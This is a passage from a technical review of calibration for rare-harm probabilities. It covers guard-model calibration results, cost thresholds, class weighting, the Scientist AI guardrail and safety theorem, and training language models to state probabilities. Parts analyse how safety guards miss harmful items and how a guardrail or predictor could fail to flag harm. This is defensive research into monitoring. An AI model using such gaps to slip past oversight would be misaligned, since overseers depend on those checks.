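*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews the evidence. Goorbergh and colleagues found in 2022 that all three methods made logistic regression strongly overestimate the rare outcome, without making it any better at ranking cases by risk. Carriero and colleagues extended this work to other machine-learning methods in 2025. In all of their simulations, models trained on the original data were at least as well calibrated as those trained on resampled data, and recalibration could not always correct the miscalibration that resampling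 caused. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) gives a more favorable account of recalibration for models built from decision trees, but also finds the largest distortions where the imbalance is most severe. Few users of SMOTE would notice the miscalibration, since none of the 71 empirical studies in the review reports a measure of calibration.

### Calibration of harm classifiers and guard models

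A guard model labels a user's request or a chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe, and its confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. Researchers usually measure how closely confidence matches accuracy with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group the labels by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct labels in each group, and average the gaps.

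Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that they tended to be overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for answers. Good classification did not guarantee good calibration. On requests designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, WildGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%.

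Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared six general-purpose language models with four guards on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The general-purpose models were small and medium-sized ones with downloadable weights, and all six were overconfident. The results show how misleading an average can be:

| Model | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful items | ECE, harmless items | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
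| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 | 8% |

OLMo had almost the lowest overall ECE of the six models but missed more than half of the harmful items. The guards were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models, but one guard missed 35% of harmful items and another missed 50%.

Hu reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant. For Llama the best constant was 9, which would turn a predicted probability of one in a million into 18%. A correction that works for moderate probabilities can therefore be useless for very small ones.

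A guard's calibration also depends on its design. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained a guard to compare how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe", instead of predicting the label directly. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0875, against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest existing guards. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.043 for a guard that outputs just a label, and 0.015 after temperature scaling. For a guard that reasoned before answering, 99.8% of the scores were at 0 or 1, and such scores can't distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million.

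None of these results shows that guards are calibrated for rare harms in ordinary use. The guard by Lek and colleagues computes its probability on the assumption that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, and half of Hu's items are harmful. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a balanced set, and a developer then uses it where one text in a thousand is harmful. If the kinds of harmful and harmless texts stay the same, a stated 90% now corresponds to a true probability of about 0.9%.

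The tests are also too small and too coarse. Even if a guard gave all 1,400 items the same tiny probability of harm and none turned out to be harmful, the upper bound on the true rate would be about 0.2%. With ten confidence bins, reports of 0.0001 and 0.04 fall into the same bin. Testing on realistic traffic wouldn't help if the ECE remained the measure, because a guard that always reports zero risk would have an ECE of only 0.001 when one text in a thousand is harmful.

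### Pooling, near misses and simulation

When an event is too rare to learn from directly, researchers can use related data, but each way of doing so relies on an assumption in place of the missing events.

Pooling combines similar events. If 100 kinds of accident each have a probability of 0.0001 and never happen together, some accident happens in 1% of trials, so 16 accidents are expected in 1,600 trials, whereas 16 of any one kind would take 160,000. This gives the total risk, but dividing it equally among the kinds assumes that they are equally likely. If nearly all the accidents are of one kind, the estimate for that kind is almost 100 times too low. Statistical models also pool, though less obviously. Wang's model assumes that each input changes the log-odds by the same amount in every case, so anything that makes ordinary cases riskier also makes the most dangerous ones riskier.

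Near misses are more frequent than harms, and the probability of harm is the probability of a near miss times the probability that a near miss turns into harm. If the two are 0.01 and 0.01, the product is 0.0001. A few thousand trials are enough to estimate the first number. But if the second comes from the same trials, nothing is gained, because

(near misses / trials) × (harms / near misses) = harms / trials

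The method helps only if the second number comes from another source, such as accident records from other sites, and also holds in the new setting.

The Alignment Research Center considers a similar calculation for AI systems. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if 20 features of the network are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. Billions of samples might not contain a catastrophe, but if the features are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. If they were always active together, the probability would be 1%.

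Simulation can produce as many rare events as needed, especially if researchers sample dangerous starting conditions more often and correct for this afterwards. This approach assumes that the simulator models the causes of the event correctly. If the simulator makes an accident three times too likely, a billion runs will give a very precise estimate of that inflated probability. Real trials can check the more frequent steps in the simulation, such as how often a valve sticks, but checking the final probability directly still takes on the order of 1/p trials.

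## Judging whether a risk is above a threshold

A decision about a rare harm often depends only on whether the harm's probability is above some threshold. When the probability is close to the threshold, judging which side it falls on takes as much data as estimating the probability.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose an operator can block an action that has probability p of causing harm. If she blocks a harmless action, she bears the cost of a false alarm, F. If she allows a harmful one, she bears the cost of a miss, M. On average, blocking costs (1 − p)F and allowing costs pM, so blocking is cheaper when

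p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 999) = 0.001. Machine-learning researchers often take this formula from Elkan's 2001 paper *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The earlier rule for precautions is a special case of the formula. Suppose a precaution costs t and prevents a harm of 1. Taking it when no harm was coming wastes t, and skipping it when harm was coming loses a net 1 − t, so the threshold is t/(t + (1 − t)) = t.

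A threshold also implies how many false alarms are acceptable. Doctors who use ADNEX, the model for ovarian tumours, often apply a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues explain that these doctors accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each operation on a malignant tumour. An operator with a threshold of 0.001 accepts blocking up to 999 harmless actions for each harmful one.

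Van Calster and colleagues warn against choosing the threshold that maximises a statistical measure. The popular Youden index, for example, adds the share of events caught to the share of non-events cleared. Maximising it implicitly sets the threshold at the event's overall frequency, however harmful each kind of error is. Accuracy is also misleading unless the threshold is 50%. If the threshold is 10%, a model should recommend surgery to patients whose risk is 20%, but this will count as correct for only 20% of them. A model that wrongly puts their risk at 5% will not recommend surgery, and will count as correct for 80% of them.

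### Losses for yes-or-no reports

To score the judgement itself, let the answer "below" incur a loss of 1 − t if the harm occurs, and let "above" incur a loss of t if it doesn't, where t is the threshold. If the harm has probability p, the expected losses are p(1 − t) for "below" and (1 − p)t for "above". The first minus the second is p − t, so "above" is the better answer exactly when p is greater than t.

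Even so, a threshold judgement is not elicitable in the strict sense. At p = t the two answers have the same expected loss, although only "not above" is true. A different loss can't fix this because, as in the proof about the largest possible harm, the difference between the two expected losses is linear in p. It must therefore be zero at some p, where the loss doesn't single out the right answer. Brehmer and Strokorb state the general result that no property with finitely many values is elicitable unless it has the same value for every distribution.

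The usual fix is to count both answers as correct when p = t, just as a distribution can have several medians. The cost-weighted error above is then strictly consistent. The change loses nothing of practical value, because blocking and allowing have the same expected loss at p = t.

Risks close to the threshold are harder to judge. The regret of a wrong answer is the distance between p and t, so it is small when p is close to t. If K harms occur in n trials, the total loss from always answering "below" minus the total from always answering "above" is K − nt, the number of harms minus the number expected at the threshold. For t = 0.001 and a true risk of 0.002, the expected difference reaches two standard errors after about 8,000 trials. For a true risk of 0.0011, this takes about 440,000.

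### Reporting a probability first

The simplest way to obtain a threshold judgement is to train a model to report probabilities, then compare each one with the threshold. Training then doesn't depend on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. Clinicians who prefer a threshold of 5% can use the same model as those who prefer 40%, and an operator who changes her mind about the relative harm of the two errors only has to change the threshold. But the probabilities must be accurate near the threshold, and when the threshold is 0.001, squared error penalizes inaccuracy there very little.

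### Extra weight on harmful cases

Many developers build the costs into training instead, by counting each harmful case k times. As with the weighted disasters earlier, the ideal report under squared loss is then

r = kp/(kp + 1 − p)

which is about 0.091 for p = 0.001 and k = 100. In terms of odds, the weight multiplies p/(1 − p) by k. A user who knows k can undo this:

p = r/(r + k(1 − r))

In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) prove that both formulas hold for any differentiable, strictly proper loss. They tested the correction on 112,120 chest X-rays, few of which showed pneumonia. A network trained with equal weights was well calibrated, but networks trained with pneumonia cases weighted 9 or 99 times as heavily as other cases gave probabilities that were much too high. After the correction, their probabilities were close to the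 observed frequencies.

Weighting harmful cases changes the model's reports, so the threshold must change too. With a weight of k = 999, a true probability of 0.001 produces a report of exactly 0.5, so the model can choose the label with the higher score. Elkan proved a related theorem about changing the proportion of negative cases in the training data. Keeping only one harmless case in 999 has the same effect on the ideal report as this weighting, although he argued that such rebalancing barely changes what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. A developer who weights harmful cases 999 times and still applies a threshold of 0.001 accounts for the relative severity of the two errors twice, and will block actions whose true risk is only about one in a million.

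With k = 100, the corrected probabilities face a proper scoring rule that puts 17% of its weight on thresholds below 0.001, compared with 0.1% for ordinary squared error. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that weighted training did harm even though this rule puts more weight on low thresholds and the correction is exact. They trained networks with log loss to diagnose chest X-rays and to classify everyday photographs. In one version, errors on a chosen class counted 99 times as much as errors on any other. In the other version, training was unweighted and they applied the weights to the finished predictions using the formula above.

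The table gives averages over five training runs. The weighted loss is the one used to train the weighted networks. The utility score rewards correct final classifications, with the same extra weight on the chosen class.

| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
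| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

The weighted networks had a higher weighted loss than the unweighted networks in every row, even though they were trained to minimize it. For every class except lung infiltration, even their best run did worse on this loss than the unweighted networks' worst run. The final classifications differed less, and for two of the lung and heart conditions they didn't differ at all, because many changes in a probability don't change the resulting decision.

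Autor and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two effects of the loss. It determines which report is best given what the network has learned, and weighting gets this right. But it also determines how much further learning reduces the loss. With a weight of 99, the ideal report is 0.99 for a patient whose chance of pneumonia is 50% and 0.999 for one whose chance is 90%, so learning to tell these patients apart lowers the loss very little.

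They also consider a simpler explanation from classical statistics, where unweighted estimates are the most precise if the noise is the same in every case. They reject it because it implies that unweighted networks should win without any adjustment, but those networks clearly lost. Wang's proof that copying rare events can make estimates less precise suggests another possible reason, because a weight of 99 works much like 98 extra copies.

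It is unclear how far these results extend to very small thresholds. The researchers calculate that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and they say it could help where the early stages of learning are very easy. A developer who needs a threshold of 0.001 should probably train with and without weighting and compare the results.

### Rewarding answers only above a stated confidence

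A language model can also make a threshold judgement by choosing whether to answer at all. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability c, the expected score for answering is

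c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when c is above t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9.

Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, which corresponds to t = 0. Kalai and colleagues show that answering "I don't know" is then never the best response, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are graded this way. They want existing benchmarks to state a threshold in each question's instructions, so that a single model can do well at every threshold. An evaluator could then check, without asking the model for a probability, whether its error rates match the thresholds.

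The equivalent rule for a harm lets a model call an action safe only if it is more than 99.9% confident. When it calls an action safe, it gains 1 point if the action is harmless and loses 999 if it is harmful. If the model abstains, the operator blocks the action. The ratio of 999 to 1 is the same as before, so the threshold is also the same, 0.001. A more ordinary target such as t = 0.9 would let the model approve actions with a 9% chance of causing harm.

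Kalai and colleagues did not design their proposal for this purpose. They say that the ideal penalty might reflect the real-world harm of an error, but consider this impractical because the harm varies between problems and users. Their scheme also penalizes all wrong answers equally, whereas calling a harmful action safe is usually much worse than calling a safe one harmful. Separate penalties for the two errors would solve this, but noise is a harder problem. At a risk of exactly 0.001, the average score for answering "safe" is zero, but the standard deviation of a single score is about 32 points. If the training data happen to contain no harm, answering "safe" always earns the maximum score.

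Language models use their confidence when deciding whether to answer, but not exactly as instructed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined Google's Gemma 27B. Without a stated threshold, the model was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 38.6%. When the researchers gave it a threshold, it was somewhat too cautious. If the threshold rose by 0.66 percentage points, the model's confidence had to rise by a full point for it to remain equally likely to answer. Errors of this size may matter little at moderate thresholds, but a threshold of 99.9% leaves room for an error of only a tenth of a point.

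### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose a model's average squared error is only one millionth above the lowest achievable value. The model may still output 0 in every case whose true risk is 0.001, because doing so adds 0.001², or one millionth, to the expected squared error in each of those cases. If the threshold is 0.0005, the model wrongly places all of these cases below it.

More generally, a model that puts a risk p below a lower threshold t must be off by at least p − t. If the average excess squared error is e, the share of all cases that have a risk of p or more and that the model puts below t can therefore be at most

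e/(p − t)²

For e = 0.000001 and t = 0.001, this limit is 100% for risks of 0.002 or more, so it rules out nothing. For risks of 0.011 or more, the limit is 1%, which doesn't help if fewer than 1% of cases are that dangerous. Guaranteeing that the model misjudges a risk of 0.002 or more in at most one case in a million would require an excess of at most 10⁻¹². Log loss gives a stronger guarantee. With an average excess log loss of one millionth, the model can misjudge a risk of 0.002 or more in at most about 0.26% of all cases.

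Calibration doesn't guarantee that a model will correctly judge whether a risk is above a threshold either. If 1% of cases have a risk of 5% and the rest have none, a model that reports 0.0005 every time is calibrated, yet it puts all the dangerous cases below a threshold of 0.001. A model that ranks cases well can also fail. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its ranking of patients unchanged. No patient would then reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

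An evaluator should therefore test the threshold judgements directly, on cases whose risk is near or above the threshold. Such cases are scarce for rare harms, but measuring the average error over ordinary cases is no substitute for testing on them.

### The Scientist AI guardrail

Scientist AI, a proposal for safer AI, depends heavily on such judgements. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build it as a system that makes predictions without having goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and a formal argument for its safety.

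The core of the system is a predictor, a model that estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by applying the rules of probability to a broad set of initial assumptions and a fixed dataset. The posterior doesn't depend on what anyone wants to hear, though it can be wrong if the data are poor.

A separate program, the guardrail, decides whether to release each answer. It gets two probabilities of a specified harm from the predictor, one for if the system releases the answer and one for if the system withholds it. It converts both to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and subtracts the second from the first. If the difference is at least a set level α, the guardrail withholds the answer, so nobody learns whether the answer would have caused harm.

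This rule differs from a threshold derived from costs, because for small risks a difference in log-odds depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. With α = 0.69, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raises the risk from one in a billion to two in a billion, but release one that raises it from 10% to 18%. An operator who weighs costs would be far more worried about the second answer. Bengio and colleagues set a minimum probability before taking log-odds, mainly to avoid infinite values, so differences below that minimum don't count. They also assume that withholding an answer is the safe choice, and say that situations where it is dangerous need a separate analysis.

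### What the predictor is trained to do

Bengio and colleagues describe requirements for training, not a finished algorithm. The main ones are:

- The data must distinguish established facts from claims, so that "the author wrote that X" does not count as "X".
- The training objective must be zero if the predictor matches the posterior on every question, and positive otherwise.
- Training must not reward or select a predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when the system releases its answers.
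- Questions about the specified harm must have at least a fixed share of the weight in the objective.

The objective can therefore take many forms, and Bengio and colleagues don't choose a particular loss. Squared error and log loss would both qualify if the objective measures each loss's excess over its lowest achievable value and gives some weight to every question.

The choice would matter a great deal for the guardrail. The required weight applies to questions rather than outcomes, so it leaves the ideal report unchanged, whereas extra weight on harmful cases would change it. But if questions about harm have 1% of the weight and the loss is squared error, a predictor that reports almost zero for every harm with a posterior probability of 0.001 would add only about 0.00000001 to the objective. The guardrail would detect no increase in risk and release the answers.

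### The safety theorem

The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail, rather than withholding every answer, raises the log-odds of the specified harm over the whole period of use by more than the designers consider acceptable. The probabilities come from the posterior.

The proof groups all possible predictors into bands with similar values of the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and assume that training never multiplies the share in a band by more than C. Then at any point in training, the share in each band is at most C × R, so the overall probability of a dangerous predictor is also at most C × R.

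This step is simple algebra, and the result is useful only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users by giving each of them 100 risky replies. If 1% of predictors misjudged any given reply and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would misjudge all 10,000. They offer this only as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence. They argue that C is small because training has no signal that favours harmful predictors. They acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed in practice.

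A predictor that rounds small risks down to zero would misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason, even without a hidden goal, so independence would be a poor assumption. Bengio and colleagues note that their argument weakens if the errors that matter for harm barely affect the objective. Errors on small probabilities barely affect squared error, so R might then be much larger than the example suggests.

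The safety case also needs the assumption that the guardrail would be adequate if the predictor matched the posterior perfectly. Checking each answer separately doesn't establish this. If a thousand releases each raised the log-odds of the same harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the odds would grow by a factor of about 22,000.

### Honest mistakes and other objections

The safety argument covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also excludes "one-off honest mistakes", along with deliberate misuse and larger agentic systems that include the predictor. Because the theorem measures danger by the posterior, it also doesn't protect against hazards that the dataset doesn't reveal. These limits matter most for rare harms, where examples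 are usually lacking.

Bengio and colleagues address the objection that a capable predictor might learn to influence the world so that its predictions come true. They reply that influencing the world earns no reward, because the dataset is fixed during training and later outcomes never affect which predictor the developers select. They also argue that such a goal could arise by accident only through a rare pattern of coordinated errors. This part of the defence depends on R and C being small.

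Another objection is that a network's answers may not reflect everything it represents internally. The design includes a component that proposes explanations in plain language, and the predictor must assign probabilities to the statements in them. If the network can express a dangerous belief in words, an auditor should be able to find it among those statements. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is only a partial solution, since some internal representations may be impossible to put into words.

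The objection most relevant to small probabilities is that nobody can compute the posterior exactly. The reply is that operators can add a safety margin. If every report is within d of the posterior probability, an operator can catch every case above a threshold t by blocking whenever the report is above t − d. With t = 0.001 and d = 0.0001, she blocks whenever the report is above 0.0009. But if d is as large as 0.001, she has to block whenever the report is above zero. Even an average excess squared error of one millionth allows an error of 0.001 in every case, or much larger errors in the few dangerous cases.

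## Training language models to state probabilities

A guardrail like the one in Scientist AI needs a probability of harm for every answer it checks. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so an operator can ask it "Will this cause harm?" and use the probability of "yes". The model can also write a probability, such as "0.1%", in its answer. The meaning of either number depends on how the model was trained.

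### What next-token training recovers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, using log loss. Log loss is strictly proper, so the ideal model gives each token the probability with which it follows the preceding words in that collection. After a question about harm, the probability of "yes" describes how often writers would continue with "yes". *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) points out that this probability matches the frequency of the event only if the texts report events faithfully and as often as they happen.

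Most texts don't mention events in proportion to how often they happen. People leave ordinary facts unsaid and discuss unusual events at length, which *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) calls reporting bias. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) measured the effect for 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023. Terrorism killed 16 people, and its share of the *New York Times* coverage was over 18,000 times its share of the deaths. For homicide, the ratio was 43. Heart disease accounted for 29% of the deaths but 2.8% of the coverage.

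Reporting bias acts like the extra weight on disasters discussed earlier, and it can greatly inflate the ideal probability of "yes". Suppose patients who take two drugs together have a fatal reaction in one case out of 10,000, and every death leads to a written report but only one uneventful case in 10,000 does. The texts then contain about as many deaths as uneventful cases, so the ideal model gives "yes" a probability of about one half. Someone who knew how much more often people write about harmful cases could correct for this, as with class weights, but that ratio is rarely known and varies enormously between harms.

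Some texts also contain guesses instead of reports of what happened. Suppose experts label actions "safe" or "unsafe" according to which is more likely. They will label every action with a 0.1% risk "safe", so the ideal model trained on these labels will assign "safe" a probability of 1 for those actions.

### What a reward for correct answers recovers

After this first stage, developers often use reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct answers. Suppose a harm has probability p, and the model answers "yes" with probability q and "no" otherwise. With one point for a correct answer, the expected reward is

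qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 1 − p − q(1 − 2p)

If p is below one half, this is highest at q = 0, so the ideal model answers "no" whether the risk is 40% or one in a million.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. This keeps q above zero, but q still isn't the probability of harm. The usual penalty is the relative entropy between the two models, multiplied by a constant β. With it, the ideal odds of "yes" are the original odds multiplied by e^((2p − 1)/β). Suppose β = 0.1 and the original model gave "yes" and "no" equal probability. The ideal q is then about 0.00005 for a harm with probability 0.001, and 0.0003 for a harm with probability 0.1. Reading q as a probability would therefore make both harms seem very rare, even though the second happens one time in ten.

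Asking a model to state its confidence doesn't help if the reward doesn't depend on the confidence it states. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37 and its stated confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get the same results.

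Wagner and Abend conclude that the sound way to get an event's probability from a language model is to have the model state it, unless developers train a separate estimator. A stated probability needs its own loss or reward.

### RLCR: correctness plus a Brier score

Damani and colleagues propose such a reward in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses how uncertain the answer is and states a confidence r between 0 and 1. Its reward is

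y − (r − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For each question, the model generates a group of responses, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

One might worry that the model would give answers it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, to get a perfect Brier score. The expected reward rules this out. If an answer is correct with probability c, the expected Brier score is c(1 − c) + (r − c)², so the expected reward is

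c − c(1 − c) − (r − c)² = c² − (r − c)²

The best confidence is r = c, which leaves a reward of c². This is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

Log loss doesn't have this property. If a model gives an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct and states 50% confidence, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Damani and colleagues show that any bounded proper rule avoids this problem if correctness has enough weight, so developers who want to use log loss here would have to cap it. The problem doesn't arise when the model only forecasts a fixed event, because it can't make its forecast easier by choosing a different answer.

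They trained on 20,000 questions and removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of them so that the model would often be uncertain. The table also gives the average ECE on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE, same task | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a prompt to analyse uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
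| Correctness reward, with a separate confidence model trained on log loss | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate confidence model trained on squared loss | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR, without the analysis of uncertainty | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward, since prompting the model to analyse uncertainty helped little by itself. But its ECE on other tasks was still large, at 0.21, and on those tasks the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. Of the two separate confidence models, the one trained with log loss did better here, but the one trained with squared loss did better on unfamiliar tasks when the training questions were mathematical.

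These are all questions that the model gets wrong fairly often. If the question is whether an action with a 0.1% risk will cause harm, the ideal RLCR response is "no" with 99.9% confidence. Claiming 100% would reduce the expected reward by only one millionth.

### ConfTuner: a Brier score over confidence tokens

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train the stated confidence without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question and then has to write a whole percentage from 0 to 100. Instead of waiting to see which one it writes, ConfTuner uses the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each of the 101 tokens. The loss is the average Brier score over all of them:

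Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

Training on this loss raises the probability of tokens whose Brier score is better than the current average and lowers the probability of the others. RLCR uses a similar comparison, but among a few sampled responses rather than all possible confidence levels.

Li and colleagues prove that the ideal model puts all its probability on the token i whose value, i/100, is closest to c, the model's true chance of being correct. The expected loss is c(1 − c) plus the average of (c − i/100)², weighted by the probability the model gives each token, and this average is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest term.

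Training used 2,000 questions and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average over five datasets, the ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral. Each result was better than that of the best competing method. The improvement was uneven, though, and Qwen's ECE stayed at 0.13 on a set of school mathematics problems. The trained Llama could also judge another model's answers. Its confidence in GPT-4o's answers had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own confidence.

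### Five proper rules compared

RLCR and ConfTuner both score a model's confidence in its own answers. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, instead train a model to forecast events in the news, and they compare five strictly proper scoring rules as rewards. With unlimited data and a perfect optimiser all five would produce the same forecasts. They differ in the weight they give to errors at each probability level. Besides the familiar Brier and log scores, the study uses three others:

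- The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²). Its weight is somewhat higher near one half.
- Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around one half.
- Beta(2,8) concentrates its weight on fairly low probabilities, with a peak at 12.5%.

Beta(2,8) is poorly suited to rare harms because its weight function, 72t(1 − t)⁷, falls to zero as t does. It puts about 0.004% of its total weight on levels below 0.001, compared with 0.1% under the Brier score. It emphasises events that happen one time in eight over those that happen one time in 10,000.

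The researchers collected 8,041 yes-or-no questions about events between July 2024 and January 2026, and used 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. One question was whether the March 2026 report would show that US consumer prices rose at least 4.0%. For each question, they gave the model summaries of news articles published before a cutoff date, and the event resolved 7 to 90 days later. The answer was yes for 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions.

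Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, a model with downloadable weights. The model wrote eight forecasts with reasoning for each training question, and each forecast got a score once the outcome was known. A forecast's advantage is its score minus the average of the eight scores, and training makes forecasts with a positive advantage more likely. Many similar methods also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the eight scores, or penalise distance from the original model. Turtel and colleagues left out both steps because these would distort the scoring rule's incentives. They trained each version for 200 steps with the same settings, adjusting a small set of added weights rather than the whole model.

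For the test, each model made five forecasts per question. The AUC in the table is the probability that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Reward | Log loss | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
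| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (original model) | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

A constant forecast of 28.5% would have a Brier score of 0.204, so the original model was already useful. Training improved it with every reward. With the log reward, for example, the Brier score fell by 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.030). Beta(8,8) improved calibration least, perhaps because it gives little weight to the low probabilities that are appropriate for many of these questions.

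The main comparison trained each model only once, so chance could explain the smaller differences. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for the log and Brier rewards, the order of the Brier scores reversed, with averages of 0.1651 for the log reward and 0.1662 for the Brier reward. The log reward still did better on log loss (0.513 against 0.524) and ECE (0.043 against 0.066), and the average AUC was the same for both.

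The two rewards differed more consistently in the type of error they reduced. The researchers used a statistical model that divides the improvement in the Brier score into less bias, less random noise and better use of relevant information. In the main comparison, better use of information improved the score by 3.7% with the Brier reward and 1.3% with the log reward, while less noise improved it by 0.4% and 2.6%, respectively. The repeated runs showed the same pattern. Noise matters less to a user who can combine several forecasts, and taking the median of five improved the Brier-trained model more (to 0.161, against 0.163 for the log-trained one). An operator who acts on a single forecast may prefer the log-trained model because its forecasts are less noisy.

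The study is also limited to one model and one dataset, and the researchers didn't tune the settings separately for each reward. The trained models wrote responses of very different lengths, so they didn't all use the same amount of computation.

### Output floors and coarse scales

Forecasts of events that happen 28% of the time provide little evidence about forecasts of rare harms. Turtel and colleagues also raise forecasts below 0.001 to 0.001 and lower those above 0.999 to 0.999 before computing any score, so all forecasts at or below 0.001 for a question receive the same reward. If all eight forecasts for a question are in that range, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even if the event happens.

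The floor keeps the log score of any valid forecast above −8, the fixed score for an unreadable answer. With a floor of one in a million, a valid forecast could score as low as −13.8, so the penalty for unreadable answers would have to be larger.

Lowering the floor wouldn't be enough. If all 7,076 training questions were about events with a probability of one in 100,000, there would be a 93% chance that none of the events happened. In that case, a log or Brier reward would always be highest for the lowest forecast in the group, and training would push the forecasts towards zero. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, the researchers would need about 300,000 such questions.

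The test would also fail to detect the problem. If 100 of the 965 test questions had been about events this rare, and the model had reported 0.001 for each, a hundred times too high, its average Brier score would have risen by about 0.0000001. The smallest gap between Brier scores in the table is 0.0003.

ConfTuner is limited by its scale, which has no level between 0 and 1%. By Li and colleagues' theorem, the ideal model writes "0" for every probability below 0.5%. A user can't recover the missing detail from the token probabilities. If the true probability is 0.1%, a model that put 90% on "0" and 10% on "1" would average 0.1%, but its expected loss would be 0.000008 higher than if it put everything on "0". Applying squared loss to the average of the tokens, rather than averaging the losses, would make 0.1% the ideal average, although the incentive to get it right would still be tiny.

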